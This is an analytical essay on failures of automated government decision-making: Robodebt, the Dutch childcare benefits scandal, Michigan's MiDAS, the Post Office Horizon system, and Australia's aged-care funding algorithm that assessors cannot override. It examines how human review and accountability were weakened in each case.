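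Inquiries can also get evidence that researchers can't. The Australian government gave the Robodebt royal commission more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

Governments order inquiries only into disasters, so their findings can't be used to estimate how often automated systems fail. Nobody has counted the systems that work, or those that fail without anyone noticing. A feature that several disasters share, such as a missing human review, may be just as common in systems that cause no trouble. Inquiries are much better evidence of how a particular check failed.

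### How Robodebt created false debts

The Australian government ran the scheme known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit fell as their earnings rose. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared these reports with the earnings employers had reported to the tax office.

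The employers' figures covered longer periods, often a whole financial year. DHS's software divided the total equally among the fortnights in the period. If the average would have reduced someone's benefit in a fortnight for which they had reported earning less, the software calculated a debt.

Imagine a cook who works for the first half of the year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 that she earns in a fortnight. Averaging produces this result:

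- average income: 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- benefit for someone with that income: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight
- supposed overpayment: (500 − 50) × 13 = A$5,850
- supposed debt with the scheme's 10 percent penalty: A$6,435

The cook owes nothing, but DHS would demand almost all of the A$6,500 she received.

Averaging adds A$1,000 to her income in each fortnight without work and subtracts A$1,000 in each fortnight with work, so the errors cancel out over the year. But she claimed benefits only when she had no work, and in those fortnights every error counts against her. The method is therefore biased against people with irregular work, although it applies the same rule to everyone. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year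 don't coincide.

If the cook's employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread her wages over those 13 fortnights alone and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give exact dates. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length, the law based benefits on actual income in each fortnight so that people would get help when they needed it.

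### The review that Robodebt removed

DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch used to be only the start of an investigation. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. DHS sometimes averaged income then too, but only in limited circumstances, and often with the recipient's agreement.

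Robodebt initially covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government later added more years. The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. To save that much, the Department of Human Services had to keep its staff out of most cases.

Recipients therefore took over the work of finding out what they had earned. DHS sent them letters asking them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't disprove the figure, the software averaged their income and DHS demanded the money. Some people had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. DHS also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people use the website.

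Failing to reply was a poor sign that someone owed money. DHS wrote to former recipients at old addresses, and in its 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact. Replying was also risky, because some people confirmed that the annual total was correct, as the letter asked, without knowing that DHS would use their answer to average their income. By 27 January 2017, the online system had produced debts based on averaging for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with.

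### Legal warnings and a misled ombudsman

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, DHS told ministers that, according to DSS, the scheme would need new legislation. But by early March, the proposal for Cabinet said the scheme needed none. The proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely said the way DHS assessed income would stay the same. Cabinet could have stopped the scheme, but the officials who wrote the proposal left out the main reason to do so.

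In September 2016, DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By Christmas, newspapers were running many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from debt collectors. There were also reports of a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, opened an investigation.

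DSS sent the Ombudsman a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which approved averaging as "a last resort" but cited no law. When he asked for earlier advice, senior officials gave him the 2014 warning and falsely said that DHS had since changed the proposal to let people correct the tax office's figures. The proposal had always allowed this. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted his report to critics for years. His investigation probably made the scheme harder to stop, because anyone who called it illegal now had to contradict an independent watchdog.

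### Tribunal rulings that applied to one person at a time

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, although the debt notices didn't explain how the Department of Human Services (DHS) had calculated the debts. Several tribunal members set debts aside because averaged income alone couldn't prove that anyone owed money. DHS should then have referred the rulings to the Department of Social Services, which could have appealed. Instead, DHS complied with each ruling for that claimant and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, so other claimants couldn't easily learn about them.

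Appeals therefore corrected individual debts but left in place the rule that produced them. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose article on averaging influenced one of the rulings, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the government had been "gaming" tribunal and court reviews. He called Robodebt a complete breakdown of the checks on government.

In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave DSS draft advice that the law didn't allow averaging. DSS never asked for a final version and didn't act on the draft. The following year, a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court. DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September 2019 that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government conceded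 a second case, brought by a recipient named Amato, and stopped relying solely on averaging that November, almost five years after the first legal warning.

### Robodebt's cost and who was responsible

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved the first settlement of a class action by recipients, Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The judge thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a massive "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

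The Royal Commission, which had far more documents, found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as a minister and later became prime minister. The investigators didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence for a criminal case.

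In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for recipients, on top of refunds and about A$112 million from the first settlement. Recipients who accept a fixed sum should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments based on individual assessments will start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered claims and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

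### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over a tiny mistake, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

The tax office used risk scoring to help find fraud. From 2012, it also treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of childcare costs, as NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports. It considered dual nationality a reason for suspicion, and it took away parents' benefits without telling them why.

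The all-or-nothing recovery rule turned small mistakes into large debts. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the state pays €10,000 and the parents should pay €2,000. If the parents pay only €1,800, the state reclaims the full €10,000. Under a proportionate rule, it might reclaim a few hundred euros at most.

Choosing whom to suspect and deciding how much to reclaim were separate decisions that did different kinds of harm. Treating dual nationality as suspicious was biased. Removing it from the risk score, while still accusing the same number of parents, would have spread the accusations more evenly but wouldn't have made the debts any smaller, because the recovery rule determined how much parents owed.

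DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, the fines rose from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. DutchNews gives two figures for the number of children removed from affected families, 3,104 and more than 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of these children would have stayed at home if the tax office had not pursued their parents.

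A Dutch parliamentary committee found in 2020 that ministers, officials, parliament and even judges had played a part in wronging parents, who had been powerless to fight back, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). A second committee's report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and the law"), concluded that the cabinet and parliament had failed residents, that agencies such as the tax office had acted unlawfully, and that the courts had offered no protection. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), the committee partly blamed a harsh political climate, in which the hunt for fraud continued for years with little notice.

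In Robodebt, Australian officials hid their legal problem from Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and a court case eventually forced the government to face it. In the Dutch benefits scandal, parents could also go to court, but the courts didn't protect them because judges accepted the harsh rule that caused the problem. *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (NL Times, 2023) reports that the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, told the second committee that the government used the word "fraud" for anyone who made a misstep.

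Compensating the victims has caused a new dispute over proof. In June 2026, NL Times (2026) described a report in the newspaper NRC that about 20,000 parents had received compensation they weren't entitled to. Officials had assumed that the tax office's records of its letters were incomplete, so the government, which had once made parents prove their honesty, relied largely on parents' word when they said they had never received a letter. The ministry neither confirmed nor explicitly denied the number, and said it couldn't reach a firm conclusion without reassessing every file.

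### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan automated fraud accusations more completely than Australia or the Netherlands did. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, decided without confirmation from staff that people had committed fraud.

Michigan Public (2015) reports that when a claimant's answers differed from the employer's, the system treated only the claimant as possibly at fault. It sent the claimant another questionnaire, which gave them little chance to explain. If the system recorded no reply within ten days, it determined that the claimant had committed fraud. A claimant who received the notice then had 30 days to appeal.

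The system made 53,633 fraud findings in this period. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 of those, or 93 percent, were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). Even if all the unreviewed findings were correct, 39 percent of the total were wrong.

A second review covered about 28,000 cases with some human involvement, Government Technology reports. By May 2017, the state had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017). This is some evidence that human involvement prevented mistakes, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. It is also evidence that human reviewers cannot guarantee correct findings, since almost half were still wrong.

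In 72 percent of the reversals in the second review, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a three-month quarter. The mistake was much the same as in Robodebt. If someone worked for six weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the next seven, averaging would make it look as if she had earned money every week and lied about it. The US Department of Labor later told the agency to stop using averages as proof.

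Fraud findings were upheld in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure alone doesn't establish the system's error rate. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified people of the accusations, so many missed the deadline to appeal. The backlog of all unemployment appeals, which had begun to grow before MiDAS started, peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016).

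The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left the decision to trained staff. It announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A refund doesn't compensate someone who went bankrupt in the meantime. Claimants had also sued, and in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

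### Horizon and the presumption that computers are reliable

The Horizon system kept the accounts of British post offices and made no decisions about people. Many of the post offices were run by self-employed "sub-postmasters", who had to cover unexplained losses. Faulty software made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office insisted that the losses were real and that Horizon's data were "wholly reliable", according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that had never occurred.

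BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015. The law presumed that computer evidence was accurate unless there was evidence to the contrary. This presumption saves time when nobody disputes the evidence, but a sub-postmaster who did dispute it had to find a fault in a system that the Post Office controlled. The inquiry found that some senior people at the Post Office knew the software, Horizon, could make errors (RTÉ, *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

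A group of sub-postmasters proved in the High Court in 2019 that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had been unreliable. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* says that 9,100 people had received over £1.2 billion in redress. The inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* says that the rest couldn't appear before September 2026 and that police were waiting for it before recommending charges.

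### The choices and checks in each case

| Case | Design choice | Who made it | Check lost or weakened | What exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Average someone's income, and treat the result as a debt unless they disprove it | DHS officials, with approval from a Cabinet that didn't know about the averaging | An officer's review before DHS claimed a debt | Two court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice |
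| Dutch childcare benefits | Treat small mistakes as fraud and reclaim everything | The tax office, under laws and political pressure from parliament and ministers | Reasons for each decision, and protection by the courts | Parliamentary inquiries, which established how far the failure went |
| MiDAS | Treat a mismatch followed by ten days' silence as fraud | Michigan's unemployment agency | A staff decision before each finding, and proper notice of it | Appeals, the state auditor and a review of old cases |
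| Horizon | Treat a shortfall on the computer as proof of a real loss | The Post Office | Proper testing of the evidence in court | A group lawsuit by sub-postmasters |

The most consistent pattern is that each organisation treated a mismatch in its records as proof and left the accused person to disprove it, usually without the information to do so. People could still appeal, but most of the errors never reached an appeal.

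### Who took the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for what the system did, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash and absorb force that would otherwise reach the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which many accounts blamed on the pilots, although the autopilot had suddenly handed them control in a confusing situation.

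Sub-postmasters used the Post Office's Horizon software every day but had no power over its design, and some went to prison for its errors. The Post Office could keep calling Horizon's data reliable as long as courts believed the sub-postmasters were thieves.

Elish's term fits Robodebt and MiDAS less well, because automation had removed the officials who would have been nearest to the decision. The first people blamed were the claimants, who had never operated the system. Stretching the term to cover them, or the Dutch parents who became "fraudsters" by filling in a form incorrectly, would lose her most useful point, which is that an organisation can put someone in charge of a machine without giving them much control.

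In Australia, anti-corruption investigators later found two senior officials corrupt. The findings concerned what the officials had chosen to hide, not a failure to supervise an automated system. In the Netherlands, the 2024 committee blamed all three branches of government. This seems fair, but spreading blame among so many people makes it hard to impose consequences on any one of them.

Under Michigan's remedy, trained staff now make the fraud findings, which is better than letting software make them alone. But if the agency gave staff two minutes per file and poor information, they would take the blame for mistakes they had little chance of catching, which is the situation Elish describes.

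### Whether automation caused the harm

Defenders of automation can object that people caused these disasters. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, says that the machine didn't fail in Robodebt and that people lacked judgement about its limits.

There is a lot of evidence that the harm did not depend on software. Averaging is simple arithmetic. In 2015, before the online system existed, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran a manual version of the scheme in which staff also relied on the tax office's figures when people didn't reply. It was officials who misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman. The Dutch tax office's recovery rule would have ruined families even if officials had applied it by hand. Well-designed software could have been safer than the manual process it replaced, because a program that applied Australian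 law correctly would not have calculated a debt without fortnightly pay records, however much a minister wanted to save.

But the objection doesn't explain why the harm spread so far. The Royal Commission concluded that automation, by "removing the human element", had been "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

Speed was part of the problem. At 20,000 letters a week, a fault that takes three months to notice affects about 260,000 people. Under the old process, staff would have reviewed about 5,000 files in that time, and some officers would probably have noticed that the debts were wrong before sending a demand. The checks outside DHS were no faster than before, with the Ombudsman needing months to investigate and the courts needing years.

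Automation also made it worthwhile to pursue much weaker suspicions. Suppose it costs an agency k to examine a case, and it has a probability p of recovering a sum D. The agency gains money on average only if:

p × D > k

If a suspected debt is A$1,000 and an officer's review costs A$300, the agency will pursue cases in which the chance that the person owes the money is above 30%. If a computer can send a letter for A$5, the agency will gain by pursuing cases with a chance as low as 0.5%. The cost of staff time had therefore protected people from weak accusations, although nobody had designed it as a check. The Royal Commission thought the 20,000 files that officers used to review each year had probably already yielded most of the overpaid money. Most of the people Robodebt added were therefore likely to owe little or nothing.

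The formula leaves out the time recipients spend looking for old payslips. Even DHS saved less than it appeared to, because it had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions from people the website had confused. By 2023, Robodebt had cost the government about A$565 million overall, according to AIhub (2023), and the 2026 settlement has added to that.

Opacity is harder to blame on the software. Anyone who saw the cook's calculation could have spotted the mistake, but DHS's notices didn't include it. Officials also left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, and the tribunal didn't publish its rulings. Automation contributed mainly by removing the person who would once have had to explain the debt and might have realised in doing so that it made no sense. The technical problem was more serious with Horizon, because sub-postmasters couldn't check the software's accounts against its inner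 workings.

The same uniformity made Robodebt easier to repair. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could refund or cancel every debt based on it without judging each recipient's honesty. The Dutch government had no single faulty calculation to reverse, and in 2026 it still couldn't say which parents its officials had wronged.

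## A tool that assessors may not overrule: Australian aged care since 2025

In November 2025, six years after ending the income averaging behind Robodebt, the Australian government began using an algorithm to determine how much help older people get at home. It barred human assessors from changing the algorithm's result because, officials said, assessors had been giving people with similar needs very different amounts of help.

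The programme, Support at Home, pays towards services such as cleaning, meals and gardening so that people can put off moving into a nursing home. Its eight ongoing funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level can leave someone with between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year too little or too much.

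### From an interview to a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person and enters the answers into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), assessors without clinical training can handle home support cases, while clinical assessors carry out the more comprehensive assessments. The tool includes 11 established clinical tests, such as those for memory and mobility, and the assessor uses the ones that apply. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* explains that the software scores the answers and applies rules to sort people into levels.

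The best account of those rules comes from Blackwood's *Dot points on override* (2026), a file of emails, talking points and a consultants' review that the department released under freedom of information law. The algorithm has three layers:

1. what the person can and can't do
2. how well someone already meets the resulting needs
3. "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and similar help

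Imagine a retired bus driver who can't shower or cook without help. His daughter cooks for him every evening, so the second layer counts cooking as a need that someone already meets. He is also becoming forgetful, which the third layer might treat as a compounding factor. That layer uses regression equations, which multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results. If forgetfulness had a weight of 3, he might reach level 5, and if it had a weight of 1, he might stay at level 4. (These weights are invented.)

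A separate algorithm rates how urgently he needs the money. That rating can matter as much as his approved level of help, because more than 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The assessor can also type notes, such as that the daughter is moving to another city in March, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Officials told a Senate inquiry that including them wasn't practical, and that the notes still help the assessor write a support plan. The note could therefore change how the bus driver spends his funding, but not how much he gets.

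The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have the force of law, set out the first two layers but omit the regression equations. In an October 2025 email in the Blackwood file, an official wrote that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it wasn't a black box. A year later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman said it would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. Both descriptions are reasonable, because anyone with the equations could follow every step, but the department hadn't published them.

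The algorithm's target is also open to question. Ideally, its designers would have tracked which services led to good results for people with different needs. The Hindustan Times article finds no public evidence that they did. Instead, experts estimated how much support someone with a given set of answers would need, so the algorithm will repeat any mistake that most of those experts share.

The article also argues that the errors of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. That is only partly right, because independent errors tend to offset one another. If each of 11 scores has a typical error of 1 point, their sum has a typical error of √11, or about 3.3 points, rather than 11. But errors in the same direction add up in full, as when a proud man loses points on question after question because he plays down every difficulty.

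### The department's case for consistency

Greg Pugh, a senior department official, told the Senate inquiry that the old system gave assessors so much discretion that the result often depended on where someone lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 percent of approvals under the old programme were for its highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 percent, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. When money is limited and people are waiting for care, giving some people more than they need makes others wait longer.

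Assessors may well have been noisy, given how often the Texas magistrates disagreed about similar defendants. But the department's figures don't measure noise. A region with older or sicker applicants should have more people on the highest level. Unspent money may also mean people couldn't find a provider. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, gave much the same explanation when critics asked why the government had underspent on aged care by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year.

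Even if the old system was as noisy as Pugh believes, the algorithm makes only part of the process consistent. It gives the same level to people with the same entries, but two assessors can still enter different answers for the same person. Pugh told senators that assessors did about 24 percent of assessments by phone, and that the tool is only as strong as the information they enter. The Ombudsman later found that the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

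### What the consultants reviewed

The department tested an early version of the tool in 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to judge whether these data were good enough to build a classification system.

Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It said it was prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding. It called the question of whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker "out of scope". It also considered it an important limitation of its opinion that a person might still make the final funding decision.

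The consultants also noticed gaps in the data. Assessors used the scales for depression and incontinence with fewer than 3 percent of participants, probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for them. They also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Dementia and depression would be sensible places to look for errors in the final algorithm, though these gaps don't prove that it underestimates either.

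The department can reply that it did more work on the algorithm before it became binding, using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to change it. But the Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Neither Taylor Fry's review nor the trial data could show what would happen once nobody was allowed to correct a result.

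### The overrides that remain

Assessors can still override the algorithm to recommend a place in a nursing home or short-term help, such as end-of-life care or rehabilitation. But they must accept its result for ongoing support at home. If the result is level 3, they may not recommend level 4. Officials made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and suggested that assessors consider culturally appropriate tests instead.

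The software still had an override function, which asked assessors to give a reason. The department monitored its use from 1 November 2025 and planned to raise any use outside the new limits with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted. The employers' contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, so an employer would have good reason to make its assessors comply.

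Accounts differ on when the government removed the broader power to override. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove it before the 2024–25 budget. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised assessors an override, which disappeared before the tool went live. In late October 2025, officials told assessment organisations that a new manual had merely "clarified" when overrides were allowed.

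These accounts are consistent if they describe different steps. The government made its decision in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, but the ban took legal effect only on 1 November 2025, when the new Aged Care Act and its rules came into force. The department published the new manual the day before. Assessors who had relied on the earlier guidance would reasonably have seen the "clarification" as the loss of a power.

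The department itself seems to have been unsure of the details. Officials were still exchanging example scenarios less than two weeks before the ban began, although the department blacked out most of that discussion before releasing it. The Ombudsman later concluded that the department hadn't understood key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not understand them.

### "A point of check and balance"

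After the interview, an official called an assessment delegate formally decides the person's level. At the Senate hearing in early 2026, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if they couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, from the department, replied that the delegate was "a point of check and balance within the assessment". She said the delegate makes sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly and that the answers accurately describe the person.

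This is a real check, but only on the data. A delegate might notice that the assessor has wrongly recorded the bus driver as able to shower alone, and prevent a serious mistake. But if every answer is correct and the level is still plainly too low, the delegate has to approve it. As Atkinson describes it, the delegate is also responsible for the decision without being able to control its most important part, which is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

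The arrangement may also tempt assessors to distort their answers. An assessor who thinks the bus driver needs level 5 can't choose it, but she might describe his memory as slightly worse than it is. Colorado's caseworkers did something similar when they couldn't correct the benefits system. If many assessors did this, the old inconsistency would return, and the department would find it much harder to see because the records would contain only different answers and no overrides.

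### Why the review figures don't give an error rate

People who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department to review it. By the time of the hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests for review of decisions by assessment organisations since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181 and reached a different decision in 24 of them, or 13 percent.

Liao gives later figures. By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 of 989 requests.

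| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department upheld the decision | 92 |
| Department varied or set aside the decision | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |

The 132 changed decisions are 22 percent of all finalised requests, but 59 percent of the 224 in which the department upheld or changed the decision. A defender of the tool could quote the first figure and a critic the second, but neither measures how often the algorithm is wrong.

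As with Michigan's appeals, the people who ask for a review may have unusually strong cases. They may also have relatives with time to help them, while someone with dementia who lives alone may not realise that anything is wrong. People rarely complain about getting too much, so reviews will miss most errors of that kind. Some people may have withdrawn because the department had fixed the problem, and others because they were exhausted.

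The department believes the rules don't allow anyone to approve an ongoing level different from the algorithm's result. If reviewers have to follow the same rules, they can correct a wrong answer in the assessment but not a bad weight in an equation. A reviewer might then uphold a level that every clinician involved considers too low, and it would appear in the statistics as a correct decision.

The number of requests is still a warning sign. The department received 170 in all of 2024–25, and 989 in about seven months under the new system. Some of the increase may come from publicity and confusion about the new law, but it is large enough to justify an independent check of the results.

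### A disease that gets worse quickly

The strongest complaints concern people with motor neurone disease, which can disable someone within months. A score based on what a person can do today will tend to understate what they will need when help arrives. This is a bias against everyone whose illness is progressing fast, and applying the rule more consistently won't remove it.

The Ombudsman's report includes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. Despite her considerable needs, the system assigned her a wait of ten to eleven months, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). One case can't show how common this is, but Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of such cases. On 3 June 2026, the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease.

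An assessor with the power to override could have moved one patient up the queue on the day of the interview. The government's change took seven months, but it should help every patient with the disease. People with rarer illnesses that progress just as quickly may not get a similar change until enough of them complain.

### Attempts to bring back human judgement

In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation that would initially cover complaints about the tool but not the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The charity MND Australia warned that this scope might miss the central issue, in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026).

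In June the government let delegates send an assessment back to the assessor if they found errors in it. This strengthened the check on the data, but the algorithm's result remained final.

The opposition senator Anne Ruston wanted a much larger change. Her bill would let qualified assessors vary the result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and offer a reassessment to people assessed since November 2025 who think the algorithm got it wrong. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate had passed the bill by early July, with only the governing Labor party opposed. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives.

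On the morning of the Senate vote, Rae promised a narrower solution. Delegates would be able to refer a case to the System Governor, the head of the health department, who would have discretion to decide it. Rae expected this to affect only a "small number of people" whose needs the tool doesn't neatly capture.

He had also claimed that Ruston's bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times, figures that Egan calls unsubstantiated. If each successful override cost A$20,000 a year, about the largest gap between neighbouring levels, A$6 billion would pay for 300,000 person-years at a higher level, though some of the money might go on reassessments. If the estimate is roughly right, the government expects assessors to raise a great many people's levels, and the ban on overrides is a way of controlling spending as well as inconsistency.

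The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that a reasonable person would lack confidence in its fairness and consistency. The department had also failed to follow two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. It had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use this to reproduce a result.

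Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* describes many of the algorithm's results as inappropriate. The investigation couldn't support that description, because Anderson's office didn't test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. His report is strong evidence of poor administration and weak checks, but it can't show that people were better off with the old assessors.

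Anderson recommended changing the law so that delegates can replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to its narrower route for complex cases, which the government expects to open in January 2027. In November 2026 a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in its interim report, including an immediate change to the law to allow overrides. An independent review of both algorithms should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

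### Where the choices went

| Place | Before November 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The assessor's own view of what someone needs | Experts' estimates of the support that a set of answers calls for |
| Data | Whatever the assessor learned | Only the answers that the software can score |
| Rule | Largely the assessor's judgement | Three layers, with the equations of the third outside the published rules |
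| Threshold | The assessor's sense of who belongs at each level | Fixed boundaries between levels |
| Override | Wide discretion over the level | None for ongoing support at home |
| Appeal | Review by the department | Review by the department, probably bound by the algorithm's rules |

Discretion over funding levels has therefore moved mostly from the assessors to the people who designed the algorithm and the government that approved it. The assessors have also largely lost their power to object to a result. Rae's new route would restore some of that power but give it to the head of the department responsible for the algorithm, who would then be both the actor and the forum in Bovens's terms.

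Noise has probably fallen, but to confirm this the department would need to show that different assessors give the same answers for the same person. It could reuse the method of a small 2022 trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors used the tool with actors playing older people. If twenty assessors each interviewed the same actor, the spread in their results would measure the noise that remains. If they also chose a level by judgement, comparing the two spreads would show how much noise the algorithm had removed.

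The department could also run the current algorithm on its 2024–25 records and compare the results with the levels that assessors approved at the time, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did with bail. The comparison would be rough because the two programmes have different levels, but it would still show whether groups such as people with dementia, people in remote areas or people assessed by phone gain or lose.

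Judging whether those changes are fair requires an independent standard. Clinicians could assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result. Researchers could also follow people whose scores fall just above and just below a boundary between levels. If assessors don't manipulate the answers, these people should be alike except in their funding, so comparing their later hospital stays and moves into nursing homes would show whether the lower level had been too low. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Single Assessment System (SAS) quarterly needs assessment data report* (2026) covers how many assessments took place and how long they took, which doesn't show whether the changes are fair.

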